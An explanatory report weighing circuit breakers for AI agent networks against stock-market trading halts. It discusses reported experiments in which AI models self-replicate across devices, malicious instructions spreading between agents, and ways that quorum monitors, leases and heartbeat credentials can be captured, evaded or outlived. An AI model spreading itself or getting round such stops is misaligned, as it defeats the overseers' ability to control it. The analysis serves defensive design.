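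The worm needed no company's servers, which matters most for stopping one like it. A model provider could interrupt most OpenClaw agents by refusing to serve them, but this would have had no effect on the worm. Patching is also less reliable, because the worm chose its method for each target. Once it could read the published advisories, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines whose weaknesses had become public only after the model's training ended.

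Content filtering may also lose its advantage. *Internet Quarantine* noted that filtering content works no better than blocking addresses if a worm changes so much that every infected machine needs its own signature. Defenders would then have to meet the shorter of the two deadlines, which for a worm as slow as Toronto's would probably still be hours or days.

The other report, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), came from Anthropic on 12 October. Zhou and Freeman argue that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as off-brand television boxes. They expect the number of infected devices to double over days and say such a worm would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

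Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes separate tests of the parts of such a worm. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, a different model ran across 15 linked television boxes at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. In a third, GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, spread an installation across all eight devices of a simulated network in four of five trials, and across seven in the fifth.

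However, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device, rather than copying itself. No smaller model the team tested could complete the sequence alone. The devices also had no password protection, which Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes as a best case for the worm. The forecast that small models will catch up by the end of 2026 assumes they keep improving at their past rate.

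Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the report (Global News, *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*). Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, said the break-in step was trivial and that calling the system self-replicating was somewhat misleading (Engadget, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*). He still expects self-replicating models to arrive, but thinks they will mainly automate work that people now do to adapt malware to new devices.

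Anthropic estimates that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host at the speed of the television boxes. If each infected device could infect another every 28 hours, infecting two million would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Tom's Hardware calculates from the same estimate that this would take about 6,300 years of agent work, but that figure adds together the time of copies that would work in parallel. A stronger reason to doubt such rapid spread is that no model small enough for these devices can yet do the whole job reliably, and a larger one needs many devices to run at all.

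The worm's size might also make it easier to detect. Sceptics of an earlier self-replication experiment told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. Detection is less likely on a television box at home, where nobody is watching the traffic. Clean-up would also be harder there. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners often can't patch such devices and have to replace them.

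### When must the response be automatic?

A response team that acts within 30 minutes of the first infection would be fast by most organisations' standards. The table shows how much an outbreak grows before people act, assuming it still has plenty of targets.

| Time until people act | Slammer | Code Red | Doubling every 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Spread is over | 1.8 times | 1.01 times |
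| 8 hours | Spread is over | About 8,000 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 days | Spread is over | Spread is over | 2.8 times |

Only an automatic defence could have contained Slammer. People could have contained Code Red if they had noticed it almost immediately and been ready to act, but not if it had started while they were asleep. Even a weekend's delay is survivable if a worm doubles only every two days. But such a slow worm may spread for weeks before anyone notices, and the time available to contain it starts running at the first infection.

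Malicious instructions passed between agents could spread much faster than these AI-driven worms, because the recipients already have models running and the attack doesn't have to transfer one. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a self-copying prompt spread between AI email assistants. Suppose agents check a forum every 30 minutes, as Moltbook recommends, and each compromised agent compromises three others at the next check. A malicious instruction would reach 75,000 agents after about ten checks, or five hours. The figure of three is invented, but the example shows how an outbreak could begin after an operator goes to bed and be largely finished by morning.

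A drawback of automatic action is that false alarms also trigger it. Blocking traffic can also do harm. Slammer was unusually easy to filter because hardly anything important used the same type of traffic. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had attacked ordinary web servers or domain name servers, blocking it the same way could have done more harm than the worm.

An invented example shows how speed and false alarms trade off. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, a real alarm sounds once ten machines have the worm, and each further infection costs $1,000. A person needs 30 minutes to check the alarm. An automatic block stops the spread immediately but costs $2,000 if the alarm is false.

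At Code Red's pace, waiting for the person allows 7.5 more infections in a real outbreak, which costs an average of $750 per alarm. Blocking automatically costs an average of $1,800 per alarm, so waiting is better. At Slammer's pace, waiting could let the worm reach all 75,000 machines, at an average cost of about $7.5 million per alarm, so blocking automatically is clearly better, even with its mistaken blocks.

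At Code Red's pace, it is better for the alarm to trigger a throttle that slows the worm tenfold while the person checks. If the throttle costs only $100 when the alarm is false, the average cost falls to about $150, most of it from false alarms. Slowing first and blocking later makes sense when an outbreak is too fast to ignore but slow enough for people to respond, provided the throttles are already in place.

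An attacker might also trigger an automatic block to cut off someone else's service. Requiring several independent monitors to agree makes this harder, but each confirmation adds delay. A one-minute wait would let a worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds grow more than a hundredfold.

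## What do trading circuit breakers do, and do they work?

Stock exchanges have decades of experience stopping fast automated activity before anyone knows its cause. US regulators approved the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in one day. The US stock market now uses three kinds of safeguard: market-wide halts that pause all trading, price bands that limit how far a single stock can move in a few minutes, and required broker checks that block faulty orders before they reach an exchange.

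### Pausing the whole market

The market-wide halt depends on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The US exchanges, advised by several trading firms, describe the procedure in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

1. Before trading opens, a central data service calculates the levels 7%, 13% and 20% below the index's previous close. If the index closed at 5,000, these are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.
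2. From 9:30 a.m., the service receives a new index value every second.
3. If the index falls 7%, the service sends out a warning message. Each stock's main exchange then issues a halt for that stock, which every other exchange must follow.
4. After 15 minutes, the main exchange reopens each stock with an auction, which gathers buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price. The other exchanges wait for it.
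5. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

The exchanges arrived at these numbers by trial and error. The first rule was based on points on the Dow, and its lower threshold of 250 points was a 12% fall in 1988. The exchanges raised it to 350 points in 1997, but the Dow had grown so much that on 27 October that year a fall of only 4.54% stopped trading. Prices fell further after the market reopened, and a second halt closed it for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would justify a halt.

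In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and set the lowest at 10%, which was too high to halt trading in the next emergency.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500. The company's trading program aimed to make up 9% of recent trading volume, according to the official findings quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). Its sales increased that volume, so the program sold faster.

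By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Standing orders to buy a large fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010) describes how traders who profit from price gaps between markets carried the disruption from futures to stocks within minutes. The Dow was soon down about 9% on the day.

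At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange CME automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) explains the rule behind the pause. Many traders place stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and in a fast decline each sale can set off the next. If the waiting stop orders would push the E-mini beyond a range of 6 index points, about 0.6% at the time, the system pauses trading. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause.

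The futures hit their low for the day when trading paused and recovered once it resumed. A single event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing suggests it did. The mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery didn't require the original seller to stop. This fits the idea that the pause worked by giving buyers time to return.

But the pause covered only futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders then went to other exchanges, which had not slowed trading and probably had fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble hit its low 83 seconds after its slowdown began, and Accenture traded at one cent 104 seconds after its own. CME Group presents the manufacturer 3M as a third case, but 3M hit its low almost five minutes before the exchange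 slowed trading in it, so the slowdown could not have caused that low. CME also had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges.

More than 300 securities traded at least 60% below their earlier prices that afternoon, according to *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a UK Government Office for Science review. The market-wide halt never took effect because the Dow had not fallen the necessary 10%, and that halt applied only until 2:30 p.m. anyway.

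Regulators responded by lowering the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, extending the hours and replacing the Dow with the broader S&P 500. They also introduced price bands for single stocks. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes these as limits of 5% or 10% around prices from the last five minutes, with the narrower limit generally for larger stocks. No exchange may trade a stock outside its band. If buyers and sellers are stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes.

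With a 5% band, a stock that has averaged $40 can't trade below $38, so it can't suddenly trade at one cent. It can still fall a long way over an afternoon, because the band moves with the average. Moving an order to another exchange doesn't avoid the band, although it did avoid New York's slowdown in 2010.

### Knight Capital and the missing limit

Some trading errors hardly move an index. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital accidentally bought 80 stocks and sold 74 others, so the effects on the overall market would largely have cancelled out. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

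Knight had installed new software for routing customers' orders, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held old code, and a setting in the new orders switched it on by mistake. The old code no longer kept track of how many shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after filling the customer's request. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

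The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject apparent duplicate orders and orders with clearly wrong prices or sizes. The controls must also block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset financial limit. The broker's chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply.

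Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but it was not connected to the system that sent orders. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. They had received 97 automated emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

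Even a simple limit on the number of trades would have helped. Knight's router averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second, so a generous limit of 100,000 would have stopped it after about 68 seconds if the pace was steady. Knight's case also shows the weakness of making the risky party responsible for its own brake, because the rule was already in force and Knight's managers believed they were complying.

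The three brakes differ on most of the yardsticks used to compare stops.

| | Market-wide halt | Price band | Broker's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All US stocks and stock options | One stock on every exchange | Orders passing through one broker |
| Stop time | Seconds after the index reaches the threshold | Immediate for trades outside the band | Before a bad order reaches the exchange |
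| Selectivity | Low, because it also stops ordinary trading | Higher, because other stocks keep trading | High if the limits suit the broker |
| Durability | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Five minutes for a pause | Until the broker changes the limit or fixes the fault |
| Concentration of control | Exchanges acting together under rules the SEC approves | The same | Each broker, under a common SEC rule |

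### Did the halts of March 2020 help?

The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States, and the exchanges stopped trading each time. These were the first market-wide halts since 1997. The percentages in the table compare the index with the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
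| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism worked. More than 9,000 stocks and other securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. To see whether the halts also calmed the market, the MWCB Working Group compared the size of second-to-second jumps in quoted prices on the four days with halts, in January 2020, and on other days between 24 February and 1 May. The jumps were unusually large on the days with halts, but soon after reopening they shrank to the level of the other turbulent days. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

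The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, and the group notes that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile, so prices might have settled just as quickly without a halt. The group's members also ran the exchanges whose rules they were judging.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reached a similar conclusion using detailed data on trades and quotes. It found that, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. It also compared companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with others just outside the index and found no significant difference. The exchanges halted both groups, so that comparison can show whether index membership matters but not what the halts achieved.

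*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to address the missing comparison with a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change around an event and subtracts the change in a comparison case that the event did not affect. The study found that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. It concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market even though they made conditions worse at first.

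These results can all be true if a halt causes a few rough minutes and then brings buyers back. It is harder to say whether the market needed the halts. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that MIT economist Hui Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as prices approached the thresholds and said trading would probably have been fine without the halts.

Kodres points out in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that a halt also gives the companies that settle trades time to catch up, check whether their members can pay, and ask for more money if necessary. Studies of prices can miss this benefit.

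### Can a halt cause the rush it is meant to prevent?

The magnet effect is the tendency of traders to act early because they expect a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Suppose a shareholder would lose $2 a share if a halt prevented her from selling. If the chance of a halt is 5%, she would accept up to 10 cents less per share to sell immediately. If it is 50%, she would accept up to $1 less. If many shareholders sell early, prices fall towards the threshold and the chance of a halt rises again.

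*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this process mathematically. Investors in the model dislike being unable to adjust their holdings while news keeps arriving. As prices near the threshold, more investors want to sell, and prices must fall further to attract buyers. Volatility rises at an accelerating rate, and large falls become more likely than large gains. In the model, a circuit breaker can raise or lower investors' overall welfare.

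The team also studied E-mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020 and found broadly the same patterns as the market neared a threshold. This is good evidence that markets become more volatile after a large fall, but weaker evidence that the breaker is the cause. A market close to its threshold has already fallen a long way, and bad news can make people sell faster whether or not they expect a halt.

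Evidence from March 2020 is mixed on whether circuit breakers pull prices toward their thresholds, known as the magnet effect. Kodres observed that prices seemed to fall faster as losses neared the 7% threshold, and took this as a sign of the effect. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% but never reached the threshold, which suggests that any pull was not overwhelming.

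The MWCB Working Group also argued that prices kept falling after the halts instead of settling at the threshold, which it took as evidence against a magnet effect. But the magnet effect concerns how traders behave before a halt, so a continued fall afterwards doesn't show that nobody rushed to trade beforehand. The halt on 16 March also provides little evidence about the effect, because it came one second after the market opened and traders could have expected it after futures hit their own limit overnight.

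A laboratory experiment allows a cleaner comparison. Lucy Ackert, who wrote the Government Office for Science review, and two colleagues set up small markets in which a large price move triggered a temporary halt, closure for the rest of the session, or no interruption. Trading sped up when an interruption was near, but prices were no further from their expected value than in markets without breakers. So traders may rush to trade before an interruption without making prices less accurate, although laboratory traders have much less to lose than traders in real markets.

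China had a worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Falls triggered both halts on 4 and 7 January, two of the first four trading days under the rule, and the authorities then abandoned it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

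The Chinese rule resembled the one that had failed in the United States in 1997. Both halted trading after a small fall in the market and closed it for the day after a fall that was not much larger. After the first halt, anyone who still wanted to sell had a strong reason to do it at once. Research on the 1997 halts, which the British review also describes, found that traders did bring their trades forward. The US thresholds of 2020 were further apart, and reaching the second would have caused only another 15-minute pause.

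Differences in how close the threshold is and how long the halt lasts may explain much of the disagreement about the magnet effect. Traders have a strong reason to rush when a nearby threshold could lock them in overnight, but little reason when the threshold is distant and the halt is short. Nobody knows how US traders would behave near the 20% threshold, which closes the market for the day, because the market has not come close to it since the rule began. Chen recommends setting thresholds wide enough to allow a market's ordinary swings, and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone.

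### What makes a common halt possible

A market-wide trading halt relies on institutions that exchanges already have. A looser network, such as one of AI agents, would need substitutes for them.

First, everyone uses the same reference price. The MWCB Working Group considered several alternatives to the S&P 500, including a fund that tracks it. But on 21 December 2020, a burst of orders pushed such a fund from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. An index of 500 stocks is much harder to disturb with a few orders. One company calculates the index at three separate data centres, but the group called it a single point of failure and recommended that an independent organisation calculate it as well.

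Traders are also identifiable. Brokers need a licence, and regulators can punish those who ignore the rules. An anonymous trader can't get around a halt by connecting directly to an exchange, because the exchange accepts orders only from its members.

Exchanges must halt even if staying open would win them business. Common rules are especially important because an exchange that kept trading could attract everyone desperate to sell. The flash crash showed the problem with one exchange slowing down while the others don't.

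Exchanges also need synchronized clocks to establish which trades happened after a halt began. In March 2020 the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 such trades. CME did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff joined a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute after each breach. Around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, and CME let those trades stand.

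Finally, the exchanges plan how to reopen. They test the procedure four times a year. Preparations for a 2019 test showed that the main exchanges had different plans for the morning after a 20% fall, and they agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. Since October 2020, futures have resumed trading five minutes before stocks, so people have some idea what prices to expect.

Cryptocurrency exchanges lack most of this. They trade around the clock, often under different countries' laws, and no common rule requires them to stop together. On 10 October 2025, after Donald Trump announced new tariffs on China, prices fell so sharply that within roughly a day exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money. USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar on some others. Traders who had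 used USDe as security on Binance could lose their positions because of a price that existed mainly there. A halt on Binance alone might have protected some of them, but would also have left them unable to sell while prices kept falling elsewhere.

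## Could a circuit breaker for agents work without a central operator?

A market-wide trading halt works because exchanges share an index, admit only licensed members and must follow common rules. An open agent network has none of these features. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would nevertheless put circuit breakers on large groups of agents. Two mostly assume that someone governs the environment where the agents interact. The third does not, but it leaves open who may trigger the breaker.

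### The three proposals

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe a breaker for a market in which agents trade services with each other. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, worry that specialised agents could together acquire abilities that none of them has alone. They would separate the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and monitor every channel in or out. The breaker works in steps:

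1. Software looks for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.
2. If a measure crosses its threshold, the market can act locally first, by raising transaction charges or limiting requests for the fastest agents or for one part of the market.
3. In the most serious cases, the market pauses all non-essential agent activity.
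4. The halt automatically sends the case for analysis. Full activity resumes once someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Tomašev and colleagues don't give numbers for the thresholds or define which activity is essential. Stock exchanges needed decades of trial and error to settle their thresholds, and nobody yet knows what rate of tool creation is normal.

The second proposal comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) imagine a market such as energy retail, in which many people let agents choose their supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly and a crowd of agents switches to it. The supplier raises its price in response, and the crowd moves on to the next one. The report recommends compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the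 resulting transaction, monitoring of how closely agents' actions move together, and tiered breakers that slow or pause trading.

A delay gives people time to react, but it may not dampen the cycle. If every agent chooses a supplier now and switches an hour later, they all commit before the price can respond, and the swing could get larger. Letting agents cancel during the delay would avoid some of this.

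These measures apply where organisations have agreed to shared rules. For agents that interact with unknown parties on the open internet, Reid and colleagues recommend only that each organisation set hard limits on its own agents' rate of action, resource use and tool use.

Di Maio (2026), in *Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures*, starts from the open network. Her note is a draft for discussion in community groups of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, and it is not an official W3C position. Its main concern is a pile-on, in which many agents with different owners target the same person without anyone having planned it. She proposes safeguards in three layers:

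- Inside the agent, a limit on contacts with any one person or organisation. An agent that reaches the limit pauses and notifies its owner.
- At the gateway, which connects agents to the outside world, a count across all the agents it serves. If too many actions share a target, the gateway pauses them and alerts the owners.
- Across the ecosystem, an emergency signal that switches participating agents to a "conservative mode", in which owners must confirm every outgoing action.

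Di Maio stresses that conservative mode is not a shutdown, but if an agent's owner is asleep, it effectively pauses the agent until the owner wakes up.

| Proposal | Does it assume a bounded market with an operator? | Who would trigger the breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Yes, with a central directory of agents and their owners | The market's automatic monitoring |
| Reid and colleagues, shared rules | Yes, or a framework that the members run together | The framework's monitoring |
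| Reid and colleagues, open internet | No | Each organisation, for its own agents |
| Di Maio | No, although each gateway has an operator | For the emergency signal, a vote of a W3C community group |

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their design needs some central enforcement. They warn that powerful people or the agents themselves could take control of it, then disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

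### Who would measure the danger?

Any circuit breaker has to measure activity, decide whether to stop it, enforce the stop and eventually let it resume. A market operator can do all four. On an open network, these jobs may be split among different parties, and some may have no one responsible for them.

Measurement is hard because no one sees the whole network. Suppose 10,000 agents each send one abusive message a minute to the same journalist, split evenly across 50 gateways. Each gateway handles 200 of these messages a minute, which may look ordinary. The journalist's email provider receives all 10,000, so it is best placed to raise the alarm.

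A malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent has no single victim, but the operator of a shared channel may notice it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that when every agent on a forum reads every post, each message reaches the whole population. With 1,000 agents, an instruction keeps spreading if slightly more than 0.1% of readers follow it and pass it on. If the forum shows each post to only 20 agents, more than 5% must do so. A forum's operator can impose this cap without anyone else's agreement, but it doesn't apply when agents use another forum.

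For the network as a whole, Di Maio suggests that agents publish anonymised figures, such as how often they act and how varied their targets are. Participation would be voluntary, and the skill registry would mark agents that opt out. Those marks might help services decide whom to trust, but they wouldn't verify the figures. A spammer could register thousands of fake agents and have them report calm activity to hide a real spike, or alarming activity to trigger a needless emergency.

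The organisations running the breaker would also have to decide whether to publish its thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues would keep them secret, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. Reid and colleagues also want secret triggers for breakers that protect shared resources. But thresholds are harder to keep secret when many independent organisations have to know them, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking that a halt followed the thresholds. The organisations could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the thresholds in advance and reveal them after a halt, so that anyone could confirm that nobody had changed them.

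### How would strangers decide on a stop?

Perez notes that no single actor, public or private, has the authority to stop an agent system spread across several companies. A quorum could decide instead, with a stop taking effect only if enough independent parties agree.

Suppose 15 organisations each run a monitor and vote once an hour, and a stop needs eight votes. During a real incident, each monitor votes to stop with probability 0.7. When nothing is wrong, it does so by mistake with probability 0.05. If the monitors err independently, the chance of a stop is

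P = Σ C(15, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(15 − k), summed from k = 8 to 15,

where *p* is the chance that one monitor votes to stop and C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* monitors out of 15. With *p* = 0.7, the quorum stops 95% of real incidents. With *p* = 0.05, the chance of a mistaken stop is about one in 5.5 million, or roughly one every 620 years. The group is far more reliable than any of its members.

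The quorum's advantage over a single monitor depends mostly on the monitors making errors independently. If all 15 organisations bought the same detection software, their monitors would tend to be right or wrong at the same time. In the extreme case, where the monitors always agreed, the quorum would be no better than one monitor. It would detect 70% of incidents and wrongly stop the network in 5% of quiet hours, which is more than once a day.

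An attacker who controls some of the monitors can make them vote for a needless stop or withhold their votes during a real incident.

| Monitors the attacker controls | Chance of forcing a stop in a quiet hour | Chance of a stop in a real incident if they stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1 in 5.5 million | 95% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 57% |
| 7 | 34% | 6% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

An attacker who controls seven of the 15 monitors can cause a needless stop if just one of the eight honest monitors raises a false alarm. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, which allows about eight needless stops a day. If the attacker's seven monitors stay silent instead, all eight honest monitors must detect a real incident to trigger a stop, and the chance of that is 0.7^8, or 6%.

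Changing the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier. If a stop needed only five votes, four silent attackers would barely matter, since the honest monitors would still stop 98% of incidents. But the same four attackers could force a stop in 43% of quiet hours by voting for one.

### Why must membership be restricted?

The table applies when an attacker has to take over real organisations. If anyone can register a monitor, an attacker can more easily invent organisations instead. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. On Moltbook, for example, a researcher had a single agent register a huge number of accounts.

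If anyone can register a monitor and eight votes stop the network, an attacker with eight fake monitors can stop it at will. Requiring a majority of all registered monitors doesn't solve the problem. If the attacker adds 15 fakes that never vote to 15 real monitors, the real ones can't reach the 16 votes they need. With 16 fakes, the attacker has a majority and can stop the network alone.

Di Maio's proposed vote could have this weakness, because anyone can join a W3C community group for free. The group would need a separate rule about who may vote in an emergency.

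One possible rule would give each verified person or organisation a single vote, however many monitors it runs. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar rule for agents, which would limit each person to one root credential and tie every agent to the person behind it. But they find no widely trusted issuer of such credentials for agents on the open internet.

A deposit is another way to make fake members expensive. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to put up money before taking on high-stakes tasks, and to forfeit it if they misbehave. If each monitor had to deposit $10,000, controlling eight would tie up $80,000. That might deter a prankster, but not someone who could earn a million dollars by taking a competitor offline for an hour. The deposit would also exclude some small charities and university laboratories that might make good monitors.

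Someone has to apply whichever rule is used, so a quorum of 15 may be less decentralised than it looks, for example if one body chooses all the members or one company owns eight of them.

### Stopping agents by not renewing their permission

An operator who wants an agent to keep going can ignore an order to stop it, even if the order is correct. Leases avoid this problem by making the agent ask for permission to continue. A service accepts the agent's requests only while the agent holds a permission that expires after, say, five minutes. The issuer stops the agent by not renewing the permission, so nobody has to find the agent or send it a message. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) shortens the lease when the danger is greater, so an agent may hold permission to read data for 60 minutes but permission to change it for only 20.

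After the issuer decides to stop an agent, the agent can keep acting for at most the lease time plus any clock error. If the lease lasts five minutes and the service's clock is ten seconds slow, the limit is five minutes and ten seconds. This does not include the time it took to notice the problem.

Shorter leases reduce the overrun but require more renewals. A million agents on five-minute leases need about 3,300 renewals a second (1,000,000 ÷ 300). With 30-second leases, they need about 33,000.

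A fast agent can do a lot of harm even in a short overrun. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulates an agent performing 100 operations per time step. Under a 60-step lease, the agent carried out 6,000 unauthorised operations, while a permission limited to 50 operations allowed only 50, however fast the agent worked. These results follow almost directly from the rules of the simulation, so they illustrate the principle more than they test it.

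Limits on the number of operations also have drawbacks. An agent that acts once an hour could keep a 50-operation permission for about two days, while one that acts 100 times a second would have to renew it twice a second. It makes sense to use both limits and end the permission when either is reached.

Leases work only where services check them. An agent with a local model doesn't need anyone's permission to delete files on its own machine, and some websites will serve any agent that connects. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that leases can fail even when services do check them, because an agent may have used its permission to obtain a second one, or to start a job that never checks the first again. Both can continue after the original lease expires.

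Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, tries to close part of this gap for agents that create helpers. The parent agent signs a short message, the heartbeat, every ten seconds. Each helper must attach a recent heartbeat when it logs in to a service. The service checks the heartbeat with a stored key and its own clock, without contacting a central server. If the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop. The helpers then lose access within the maximum age of a heartbeat plus the interval between heartbeats plus clock error, which is 40 seconds with the recommended settings.

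In one test, 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy all lost access within the predicted time. Deochake also reports a 90-fold reduction in overrun compared with OAuth, a common login system. That figure is 3,600 seconds divided by 40, so it mostly reflects a comparison with hour-long login tokens. A thief who copied the parent's signing key could keep producing heartbeats until the services received an instruction to reject the key. The scheme helps operators stop agents that their own agents created, but gives them no power over other people's agents.

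### What happens when the issuer fails or the network splits?

Under a lease, an outage at the issuer has the same effect as a refusal to renew. If a million agents renew their five-minute leases at the last moment and the issuer crashes, half lose access within two and a half minutes and all within five. When the issuer comes back, a million requests are waiting, and clearing them at 3,300 renewals a second takes another five minutes.

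Renewing halfway through each lease would let every agent keep running through a two-and-a-half-minute outage, but would require twice as many renewals. Longer leases or grace periods would cover longer outages, though each added minute would also let a harmful agent run a minute longer.

Losing access during an outage is acceptable for an agent that posts on forums but possibly dangerous for one that controls a cooling system. The issuer also becomes a target for attackers, because anyone who can knock it offline can stop a million agents without winning a vote.

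If an issuer sends out a revocation message, services that miss it will keep accepting the agent. The issuer could wait until every recipient confirms receipt, but Parakhin notes that a single offline agent can then delay the process or force the issuer to proceed without confirmation.

Requiring a quorum of monitors to vote for a stop also tends to leave agents running when the network splits. Suppose a cable failure separates the 15 monitors into groups of eight and seven. The group of seven is too small to order a stop. The group of eight can order one only if all its members agree, so its chance of stopping a real incident falls to 6%, the same as if an attacker had silenced the other seven. If the network splits into three groups of five, no group can order a stop.

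The monitors could instead issue the leases jointly, with eight signatures required for each renewal. If the monitors were then split into three groups of five, no group could renew a lease, and every agent would stop. An attacker who controlled seven monitors could also withhold their signatures, so that every renewal would need all eight honest monitors. If each honest monitor is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 8% of renewals would fail.

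The right default depends on what the agent does. When the issuer is unreachable, permission to move large sums or create new agents should probably lapse quickly, while permission to read public web pages can probably continue. An agent that runs safety equipment needs a longer lease and someone on site who can take over.

### Who decides when to reopen?

The measurement that triggered a breaker doesn't help much in deciding when to reset it. If a breaker pauses all messages because there were too many, the number of messages falls to zero whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. The decision to reset therefore needs other evidence, such as an explanation of what went wrong or a trial in which a few agents resume first.

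The market's operator can demand this evidence in a bounded market, but on an open network the agents' operators hold much of it, and they have an interest in claiming the problem is over.

Di Maio would limit how long the emergency vote's authority lasts, so a stop would presumably lapse unless the group renewed it. An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken or malicious stop. But seven captured monitors could end a justified stop by staying silent, since all eight honest monitors would have to vote to extend it. If stops instead lasted until eight monitors voted to lift them, the same seven could prolong a false stop. An expiry date is probably the better default where leases or individual services can still block the worst agents, because the network-wide stop isn't the only protection there.

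### Has anyone tried it?

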